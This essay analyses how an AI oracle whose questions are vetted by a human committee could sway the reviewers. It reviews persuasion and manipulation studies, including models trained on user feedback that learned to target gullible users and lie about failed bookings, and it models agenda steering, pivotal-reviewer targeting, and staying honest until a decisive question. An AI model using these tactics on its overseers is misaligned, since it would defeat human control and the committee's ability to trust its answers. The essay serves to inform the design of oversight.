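The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to elite debaters. All 56 of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000. In a later experiment, the researchers recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

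| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the debaters has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. After allowing for chance, they found none who was more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

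The second experiment tested whether the debaters could catch up. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (These figures compare the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, which is why the lead starts at 6.0 and not 4.6.)

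The lead disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. It had been writing 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did about as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Even with short messages, then, it was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it doesn't show how much a committee would gain by limiting only the length of written answers, which a reviewer can already read at her own pace.

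Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to participants' sense that the other party had made things up. If reviewers react the same way, a long answer full of claims could impress them whether or not the claims are right.

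The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This offers a committee limited reassurance, since a reviewer who reads forty answers a quarter never goes ten months without another one. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations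 sustain or compound the effect.

Two differences limit what these results imply for reviewers. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas an oracle's operators would tell it to answer the question. If training has given the oracle a reason to influence people, it may try to persuade them anyway, but the experiments do not show how likely that is. The people the AI persuaded were also paid survey participants with no duty to be sceptical and no particular expertise. Knowledge seemed to help a little, as the AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were members of the public, though, so this may not extend to specialists. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives might persuade the people who audit it, but they didn't test this.

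### Advisers with a hidden aim

A reviewer who wants advice may be easier to influence than one who is listening to an argument. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants advice from one of three assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first tried to benefit the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and its instructions promised it 100 points for succeeding. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

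Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns. For emotional problems, they switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one.

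The paper gives two sets of figures for purchases. Its results section reports harmful switches in 61.4 per cent of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one, while its abstract has 62.3 and 35.8 per cent. The difference is therefore either 33 or 26 percentage points. The effect size in the paper, a Cohen's h of 0.68, fits the results section. (Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 large.)

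The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. If that holds more widely, an oracle would not need special knowledge of psychology to mislead its readers. Most participants also found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchasing situations, only 13.2 per cent of those who talked to the hidden-aim assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with the tactics. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have been suspicious. The choices were also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

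Reviewers may not discount an oracle's advice even if they know it might have an ulterior motive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered participants two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less influence.

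This result is discouraging because anyone who compared the funds could have found the right answer. A general warning that the oracle may have its own aims would probably not help a reviewer much, since reviewers often have no such simple comparison to make.

### Reasons and unanimous advice

Reviewers will want the oracle to explain its answers so that they have something to check, but an explanation may also make an answer more persuasive. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people in Russia judge eighteen moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard an "AI", actually recordings in a synthetic voice, which gave one group only its answers and gave the other group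 a sentence or two of philosophical justification as well.

On twelve of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the usual moral view. Participants conformed more to the AI when it gave reasons than when it didn't, by 0.80 standard deviations. They conformed slightly less to the AI with reasons than to the human majority, by 0.22 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Venerina and colleagues call the two equivalent, but with only about forty people in each group, it is safer to say they detected no difference.

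Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with human actors, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group with the AI that gave reasons. People apparently went along with the human majority in public while keeping their own opinion. The paper concludes that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. If so, a secret ballot might protect a reviewer from her colleagues' pressure but not from the oracle's arguments.

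The study needs to be repeated before a committee relies on it. The paper's description of its main measure is confusing. It counts closeness to a set of "predicted" answers as conformity, but it describes those answers as coming from the control group and the scripted answers as opposing the control group's. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed solution, so the results cannot show whether the AI's reasons made anyone's judgment worse.

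Another precaution is to ask several AI systems and see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 participants in Japan, who looked at profiles of real people and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. They made a first guess, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right 70 per cent of the time and explained its prediction in ordinary language.

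In two of the three tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. The number of advisers had little effect on how readily participants changed their answers, but agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. The table shows how often participants adopted the majority view of five advisers after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
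|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Second date | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser clearly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, while the drop in the income task could be due to chance. Participants who started with the right answer about someone's income kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers agreed on the wrong answer, but 60 per cent of the time when one of the three dissented from a wrong majority. However, the researchers did not assign agreement at random. The advisers' predictions probably coincided more often for clear-cut profiles, so the profiles may explain part of the difference.

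In a further test, the researchers gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational style, none of which significantly affected accuracy or reliance. How human the oracle appears therefore seems to matter less than who agrees with it. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone can copy an AI cheaply to create an "artificial majority". If a committee put the same question to five copies of one oracle, a unanimous reply might impress the reviewers even though the copies share the same errors and aims.

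### Singling out the people who can be swayed

The experiments so far measure average effects, but an oracle may not need to influence the average reviewer. It could concentrate on a reviewer whose votes shift more than her colleagues' in response to its answers. The early evidence that training can produce this behaviour comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

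The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users played by other language models, which then rated the conversations. The researchers trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle several times. They did this in four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

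At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating from them. Within a few cycles, the model learned to exploit this. For example, when a booking failed because of a technical error the user couldn't see, the model told the user it had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by making only a minority of users gameable. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the text for the others suggested independence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the background text did not describe the gameable users as gullible. The model learned to target these users without being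 instructed to, because treating the two groups differently earned the best ratings.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every cycle, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when this made up three quarters of the training data. They also had another AI model veto harmful conversations before the training could reward them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking, a form of deception that is harder to detect. Vetoing the worst conversations had left the subtler ones as the best way to earn a good rating.

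Standard tests missed most of the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Safety training improved some scores without making the model much less harmful in the therapy-like conversations. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a committee that tested its oracle on standard questions could find no problem and still have one reviewer at risk.

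The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so someone reading that reasoning would have seen a well-meaning adviser with poor judgment.

An oracle can target people only if it has information about them. Williams and colleagues point out that the paid annotators who usually rate a model's answers are safer from targeting than users, because the model generally has no information about them. It can still learn tricks that work on people in general. Annotators are also less protected if they talk to the model themselves, since their messages reveal what they are like.

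Reviewers on a vetting committee may reveal a good deal about themselves by drafting or amending questions, publishing reasons for their votes and asking follow-up questions in their own style. One receptive reviewer out of nine is also about 11 per cent of the people judging the oracle, compared with 2 per cent in the experiment. But if all nine read the same answer, the oracle cannot treat one of them differently, the way the model did in separate conversations. It would have to include something that appeals to the receptive reviewer and that the other eight like or ignore.

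The simulation leaves some doubt about how real people would fare, because language models supplied the ratings and the researchers deliberately made some of these simulated raters easy to exploit. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They also tried training the model over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to be informative. The experiment therefore did not test whether an oracle could gradually win over one reviewer through many answers.

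### Targeting in newer models

More recent work shows that current models can target people without special training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service assistants that had a hidden commercial goal. Each of its 540 scenarios gave a customer two options. The researchers first asked a model to choose between them several times, then instructed it to promote the option it had not preferred. They also changed one sentence in the customer's message, so that the customer was, for example, either very short of money or not worried about it. They counted the model as targeting the customer if it used the customer's situation as leverage more often in the first case and the hidden goal had caused the increase.

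Fourteen of the fifteen models promoted the hidden goal, and twelve targeted customers who had disclosed distress or financial strain. Among the nine open-source models, the goal increased the use of leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with no money worries, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for those who weren't distressed. When the researchers told these models to hide the goal and sound neutral, the gap for distress disappeared, but the gap for financial strain was still 10.2 points. An adviser that sounds neutral may therefore still be exploiting what a customer has told it.

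The models did not target every weakness. The open-source models used a customer's lack of knowledge as leverage slightly less often than a claim to be knowledgeable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries as leverage less often than their absence. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, though it is unclear whether this would also prevent targeting that a model had learned from feedback, as in the 2024 experiment.

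Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect the behaviour from the text alone. They trained small language models on labelled examples, and the best of these distinguished exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 79 per cent accuracy when given only the reply, and 83 per cent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of weakness that were not in their training data. They also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of others, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies use many of the same words.

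When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, detectors trained only on open sales talk could barely tell whether a recommendation served a hidden goal. Training them on several styles of instruction, including covert ones, improved detection considerably. A committee would struggle to collect such examples for an oracle whose aims, if any, are unknown.

The study measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did, so it doesn't show how much targeting adds to persuasion. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model which understands someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the arguments most likely to overcome that person's resistance. It might also gradually change what the person wants while appearing to serve their wishes. The earlier experiments that Jiang and colleagues review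 had mixed results. In one, GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent, but in another, tailoring political messages to their readers added little. They also cite a study with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to attempt manipulation did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A test that only counts an oracle's manipulative sentences could therefore give a poor estimate of its influence on a reviewer.

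In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported that a software maintainer had resisted pressure from an AI agent. Maintainers decide which changes to accept into software, so their position resembles a reviewer's. We can't tell from one refusal how often other people would give in. Open pressure is also easier to recognise than the covert influence in Sabour and colleagues' trial, where most participants thought the manipulative assistants had helped them.

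## How shifts in a few reviewers change the committee

When an oracle changes reviewers' opinions, the effect on the committee's verdicts depends on how close the votes are and on whether reviewers follow one another. Changing one reviewer's mind has no effect if the committee would have reached the same verdict anyway. A slight shift across the whole committee can alter many verdicts over a year, even if it is too small for any reviewer to notice in herself.

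### From opinions to verdicts

Take the earlier committee of nine, which needs six votes to approve a question. Suppose a question is so borderline that each reviewer approves it with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Nine people can vote in 512 equally likely ways, and 130 of these include at least six approvals, so the question passes 25 per cent of the time. Here is what happens if the oracle's earlier answers have shifted some of the reviewers:

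| Change in the reviewers | Chance that the question passes |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| All nine move from 0.5 to 0.55 | 36% |
| One becomes certain to approve | 36% |
| Two become certain to approve | 50% |
| All nine move from 0.5 to 0.61 | 51% |
| Two become certain to refuse | 6% |

An increase of five percentage points in each reviewer's chance of approving a question would be hard to notice. If all forty questions in a quarter were borderline, it would add about four approvals.

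When the reviewers are all alike, the oracle gains almost nothing by concentrating its influence on a few of them. Winning over two reviewers completely has a much larger effect than nudging all nine by 0.05, but it is also a larger change. It raises the reviewers' probabilities by 1.0 in total, while the nudge raises them by only 0.45. If the oracle spread a total of 1.0 evenly, each reviewer's probability would rise to about 0.61 and the question would pass 51 per cent of the time.

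When some reviewers have already made up their minds, the oracle gains more by concentrating its influence on the undecided ones. A reviewer is pivotal, meaning that her vote decides the outcome, only if exactly five of her eight colleagues approve. Suppose four reviewers are certain to approve, three are certain to refuse and two are undecided at 0.5. The question again passes 25 per cent of the time, because it needs both undecided votes. If those two move to 0.725, the total change is the same 0.45 as before, but the chance of approval rises to 53 per cent instead of 36. If the oracle wins them over completely, approval is certain. The committee's average opinion rises by five points in both 0.45 cases, so someone who tracked only that average would miss the difference.

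Different reviewers may also be pivotal on different subjects. The oracle gains little from swaying a receptive reviewer who is never pivotal, but a fairly resistant one who often has the deciding vote may be worth a great deal of effort.

These figures assume the reviewers vote independently. Reviewers who have read the same slanted answer may make the same mistake, so a six-vote majority may be weaker evidence than it looks.

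### Persuading a reviewer who reasons perfectly

An oracle could shift votes without lying, even if the reviewers reason perfectly and know that it wants their approval. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this can happen, using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions. He chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly to a judge, who knows how he designed the investigation.

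The same numbers fit a reviewer who believes that 30 per cent of the questions in some field are safe. She approves a question if its chance of being safe is at least 0.5, so without further information she refuses them all. Suppose the oracle wants approvals and can design the test that screens the questions. For every 100 questions, its best test works like this:

1. It passes all 30 safe questions.
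2. It also passes 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, or three in seven, and fails the other 40.
3. The reviewer knows these rates. When a question passes, she correctly puts its chance of being safe at 30 in 60, which just meets her standard, and approves it.

The oracle gets 60 approvals, twice as many as it would get with a perfectly accurate test. The reviewer holds no false belief, but the test has not made her decisions more accurate. If she had refused every question, she would have been right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the test, she is right about 30 safe questions and 40 unsafe ones, also a total of 70.

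This kind of persuasion is limited because a rational reviewer's beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it. Here 60 per cent of questions leave her at 0.5 and 40 per cent leave her at 0, which averages to 0.3. If she demanded a 0.9 chance of safety, she would approve at most 0.3/0.9, or 33 in every 100 questions, and 30 of those would be safe. The oracle can therefore gain much less when the reviewer's standard of evidence is higher.

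Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their judge, who is undecided when she convicts, would benefit from even a little extra information. Suppose a reviewer adds her own check, which catches half of the unsafe questions and never flags a safe one. If the oracle did not expect the check, the check would remove 15 of the 30 unsafe questions that passed the test. But if the oracle knew about the check, it could design a laxer test that passed 60 unsafe questions along with the 30 safe ones. The check would catch 30 of the 60, and the oracle would again get 60 approvals, half of them for unsafe questions. A check that the oracle can anticipate may therefore not help the committee.

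### Winning one reviewer through another

The oracle may not need to persuade each reviewer separately. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project and can choose which members receive the detailed evidence. A member who takes the time to read it learns for certain whether she would gain or lose from the project.

Suppose a member gains 1 from a good project, loses 1 from a bad one, and gives up 0.2 to read the evidence. A member who thinks her chance of gaining is below 0.2 refuses without reading, and one who thinks it is above 0.8 approves without reading. Anyone in between would read the evidence if she received it. If she received none, she would approve if she thought her chance was 0.5 or above.

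Now suppose a chemist and a lawyer must both approve. The chemist puts her chance of gaining at 0.6 and the lawyer puts hers at 0.4, and any project good for the lawyer is also good for the chemist. If the sponsor gives the evidence to the lawyer, the project passes 40 per cent of the time. If he gives it to the chemist instead and she approves, the lawyer raises her own estimate to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and approves without reading the evidence. The project then passes 60 per cent of the time. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

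A cascade can win over someone who would never have read the evidence. Suppose the lawyer had started with an estimate of 0.16 and the chemist with 0.3. Deciding alone, the lawyer would always refuse. But the chemist's approval would raise the lawyer's estimate to 0.53, and the project would pass 30 per cent of the time. Adding a second person with a veto can therefore help the sponsor.

The sponsor's most valuable ally is a reviewer whose colleagues consider her open-minded and careful. An enthusiast is less useful to him. If the chemist had started at 0.9, she would have approved without reading the evidence, and the lawyer would have learned nothing from her approval. The sponsor would then have had to persuade the lawyer directly, with a 40 per cent chance of success.

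In the committee of nine, suppose the other eight reviewers each go from a 0.5 to a 0.6 probability of approving a question when one respected colleague announces that she will approve it. If the oracle wins her over, the question has a 59 per cent chance of passing, compared with 36 per cent if it wins over someone whom nobody follows.

An oracle whose answers go to everybody can't give evidence to one reviewer alone, but it can write an answer that only one reviewer is able to check. If the crucial step is a statistical argument, the other reviewers rely on the committee's statistician. Caillaud and Tirole assume that the evidence is genuine and that whoever studies it learns the truth. An oracle that could mislead the statistician would win both her vote and her colleagues' votes.

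The cascade also depends on the reviewers having related interests. If the others could learn nothing about their own gains from one member's gain, her approval would not sway them. In the two-member model, the sponsor does better the more closely the members' interests are related. Letting the members talk to each other doesn't necessarily stop him, although Caillaud and Tirole call this result fragile.

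### Different majorities for different answers

When reviewers disagree, the oracle can assemble a different majority for each answer. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses a politician who designs a public test of a proposal before a group votes on it. The paper's smallest example has three voters, but the example works just as well with nine reviewers in three blocs of three, say from universities, industry and the regulator.

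Suppose the answer to a question will have one of three equally likely uses. Each use benefits one bloc by 1.1 and harms each of the others by 1.

| | Use A | Use B | Use C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Industry | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Regulator | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

With no further information, every bloc expects to lose 0.3 and refuses. If the reviewers knew the exact use, two blocs would still refuse. But suppose the oracle truthfully rules out only one use. If it rules out C, the universities and industry each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. Each expects to gain 0.05, so they approve the question with six votes, while the regulator's reviewers are certain to lose 1. Whichever use the oracle rules out, two blocs will approve, so the question always passes. Over many such questions, every bloc loses an average of 0.3 per question.

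Alonso and Câmara prove that when a proposal can pass without a unanimous vote, fewer voters benefit from the politician's test than are needed to pass the proposal. Under a six-vote rule, at most five of the nine reviewers can benefit, and at least four do no better than they would have without the information.

This can happen even if the reviewers would all agree once they knew the facts. Suppose one reviewer objects to any flaw in a question, while another is less concerned about small flaws but very concerned about serious ones. Both would approve a question they knew was harmless and refuse one they knew was flawed. The oracle could first share good news that slightly reassures everybody, then add a detail about the remaining risk. If the detail suggests that any flaw would probably be small, the second reviewer may approve. If it suggests that the question is probably harmless but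 that any flaw would be serious, the first may approve. Either approval may complete a majority, although both reviewers would have refused after hearing only the good news.

Requiring more votes forces the sender to reveal more, because it must also satisfy the reviewers who are harder to persuade. Alonso and Câmara show that every voter prefers unanimity to any weaker rule if they would all agree under full information and they rank the possible cases in the same order from best to worst. If they disagree, a stricter rule may block proposals that some of them want. The result also assumes that the sender wants approval. An oracle that gains from a refusal would need to persuade only one reviewer under unanimity, but four under the six-vote rule.

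A committee might try to get the same benefit by promising to refuse every question whose risks the oracle has not fully disclosed. Alonso and Câmara explain why such a promise is hard to keep. Once the reviewers have very good but incomplete information, a majority may prefer to approve, and the minority would struggle to prove that the disclosure was inadequate. A voting threshold is easier to enforce because anyone can count the votes.

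### How an oracle differs from these persuaders

In all three models, someone outside the group decides what to investigate or who sees the evidence. An oracle that answers only approved questions has less freedom. It can't design a screening test unless someone asks for one and the committee agrees, and it can't comment on a question before the committee votes on it unless an earlier answer gave it the opportunity. The committee should therefore be harder to persuade than a judge who depends on the prosecutor's investigation, at least while the committee really controls the questions.

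The oracle also cannot prove how it chose its words. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that the investigation clears four out of seven innocent defendants, but nobody can see the rule an oracle uses to decide which facts to include. A rational reviewer would therefore trust a favourable answer less than the model assumes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more from a rational reader than it does in their model, so the oracle could win at most 60 approvals in 100 from a reader with those beliefs and that standard.

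Real reviewers might exceed the ceiling because they aren't perfectly rational. Participants in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, for example, followed a chatbot just as readily when they knew it served a bank. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

The models also differ in what the sender must know. In the basic model, it knows exactly what the reader believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If a reviewer approves questions she thinks are at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, a 40 per cent approval rate could mean that she thinks anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent of questions are safe, so the oracle could badly misjudge how much persuasion she needed. It might not even know the approval rate, because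 it never receives the questions the committee refuses. However, *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) finds that a persuader can control a large election without detailed knowledge of the voters and with almost no ability to commit itself in advance. This result depends on the size of the electorate and may not carry over to a committee of nine.

Working out the best message also requires a list of everything that might be true. A contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expects that making such a list would be practically impossible in most cases. This makes the models less reliable as forecasts of what an oracle would write, though an oracle could learn from experience which answers lead to approvals without an exact solution.

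### Who sits on the committee

The models so far keep the committee's membership fixed and change what the members believe. Over several years, the oracle's answers could also affect who serves on the committee. The closest evidence comes from companies, where a board of directors monitors a chief executive who may influence the choice of directors.

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the choice of new directors as a negotiation between the chief executive and the existing board. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with potential replacements. A successful chief executive can therefore obtain a less independent board, which monitors him less. It may be sensible for the board to agree, since a proven chief executive is hard to replace and may need less supervision.

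An oracle's good answers could change who sits on the committee, even though the oracle doesn't negotiate over seats. Suppose it helps a ministry find three useful drugs in two years. The officials who appoint reviewers may come to see the sceptical reviewers as obstacles and look for replacements who will approve more questions. Such a change would not necessarily mean the committee had been captured, because an honest oracle could produce the same pressure and relaxing the vetting somewhat might be justified.

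Formal independence doesn't guarantee careful monitoring. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied listed American companies from 1996 to 2010 and measured "co-option", the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which averaged 0.47. Boards normally become more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly, but a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option weakened this link by about two thirds. Chief executive pay and corporate investment were also higher at companies with more co-opted boards. Even directors who met the legal definition of independence monitored less if they had joined after the chief executive.

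Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure, so it might simply reflect his experience or success. Coles and colleagues got similar results after controlling for tenure. The results also largely held when they used new stock-exchange rules from 2002, which forced some companies to appoint more independent directors and so raised co-option for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance. One weakness is that the researchers counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, because companies rarely admit to dismissing anyone.

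A longer record suggests that boards change slowly. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) draws on data on American companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. As Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts, boards became less independent during a chief executive's tenure, especially after good results. But the share of independent directors fell by an average of only 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a ten-member board would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one.

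These findings are compatible, because Graham and colleagues mostly counted formally independent directors, while Coles and colleagues found that formal independence is a poor guide to how closely directors monitor. A vetting committee could likewise keep the same number of formally independent reviewers for years while those reviewers became easier on the oracle.

Graham and colleagues also found signs that chief executives can keep their power after their ability no longer justifies it. When a powerful chief executive died in office, the company's share price did about 3 per cent better than after the death of a less powerful one. If power had simply reflected superior ability, the share price should have done worse.

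If the nine reviewers serve three-year terms and three seats fall vacant each year, after two years six of them will have joined since the oracle began work. That would be a co-option of 0.67, and those six could approve any question by themselves. The figure would be the same if the oracle had no influence, so a committee can't use it to measure capture. In a company, the date of a director's appointment is informative because a chief executive already in office probably had a say in the choice. For a vetting committee, it would be more useful to know who proposed each new reviewer and whether that person's standing depends on the oracle's answers.

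Rules about who can hold seats may also shift influence elsewhere. After the 2002 rules required most directors to be independent, Graham and colleagues no longer found that boards lost independence during a chief executive's tenure. But the longer chief executives served, the more likely they were to also chair the board, and this tendency was stronger than before the rules. On a vetting committee, influence might similarly shift from choosing the reviewers to choosing which questions they see.

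### What the committee asks about

Alonso and Câmara start by observing that people who must vote on a matter often can't choose what gets investigated. Jurors depend on the prosecutor's questions, and legislators on reports the executive commissions. A vetting committee is supposed to have that choice, but it can lose it without any change in the rules, because it votes only on the questions people propose.

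An oracle can affect those proposals by suggesting follow-ups. Suppose the reviewers ask whether a shorter vetting procedure would be safe. The oracle answers cautiously and adds that it could be more precise if they asked which kinds of question could skip the full procedure. The suggestion sounds helpful, but it assumes that some kinds can. If the committee approves the follow-up question, its discussion moves from whether to relax the procedure to which questions to relax it for.

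The oracle can also get a refused question approved by suggesting new wordings. Suppose a borderline question has a 25 per cent chance of passing in one vote. If the oracle supplies four versions and the committee votes on each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 68 per cent. The real figure would be lower, since reviewers who dislike one version will probably dislike the others for the same reason. But only one version has to pass, and the oracle can keep producing new ones with almost no effort.

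Inconclusive answers can steer the agenda in the opposite direction. Suppose the committee starts the year with twenty questions about drug design and twenty about the oracle's own reliability. The oracle gives a definite answer to every drug question but replies "undetermined" to half of the reliability questions. People tend to build on answers they can use, so suppose each later quarter's forty questions are divided between the two subjects in proportion to the definite answers each received in the previous quarter.

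| Quarter | Questions on drug design | Questions on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 27 | 13 |
| Third | 32 | 8 |
| Fourth | 36 | 4 |

By the end of the year the committee has almost stopped asking about the oracle's reliability, although nobody voted to stop and every definite answer could have been true. Real proposers would not follow such a neat rule, and a reviewer who noticed the trend could reverse it by proposing more questions. The example depends on people dropping a subject because it has been unrewarding, which is usually sensible.

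Such a shift would be hard to attribute to the oracle, because "undetermined" is often the right answer, and an honest oracle might give it more often to questions about its own reliability than to questions about chemistry. To call the shift capture, someone would have to show that the oracle could have answered more of the questions than it did. A needless "undetermined" can go unchallenged for as long as nobody else knows the answer, whereas a false answer may eventually be discovered.

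### How far the committee trusts the oracle

An oracle may deserve the trust it earns with accurate answers, but an oracle with other aims could earn trust in the same way. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

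How much a good record should reassure the committee depends on how the reviewers think an untrustworthy oracle would behave. Suppose they start with even odds that the oracle is trustworthy, and assume that an untrustworthy one would mislead them in a random 5 per cent of its answers and that they would notice. The chance that it is trustworthy should then rise to 89 per cent after forty accurate answers, and to more than 99.9 per cent after 160. But if an untrustworthy oracle would answer honestly until a particularly important question arrived, both kinds of oracle would have given 160 accurate answers. The reviewers would have learned a good deal about the oracle's ability but nothing about its motives, and the chance would still be 50 per cent.

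An untrustworthy oracle might mislead the committee when it would gain more than its reputation is worth. Suppose that being trusted is worth one unit to the oracle each quarter, and that it has a one-in-ten chance of being replaced at the end of each quarter. It can expect to last ten quarters, so its reputation is worth about ten units. Misleading the committee would leave it worse off if it gained two units by doing so, but better off if it gained twelve. If it learned that it would be replaced at the end of the current quarter, any gain above one unit would be enough. A long honest record is therefore least reassuring on the most important questions and shortly before the oracle is due to be replaced.

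Beginning with minor questions limits what the committee can lose while it knows little about the oracle. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analyse repeated advice in which one party controls the stakes. They find that if the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start low and increase over time. In their model, though, the person receiving the advice knows how far the two parties' interests conflict. A vetting committee doesn't know this about its oracle, and a patient oracle could answer the minor questions honestly to reach the major ones.

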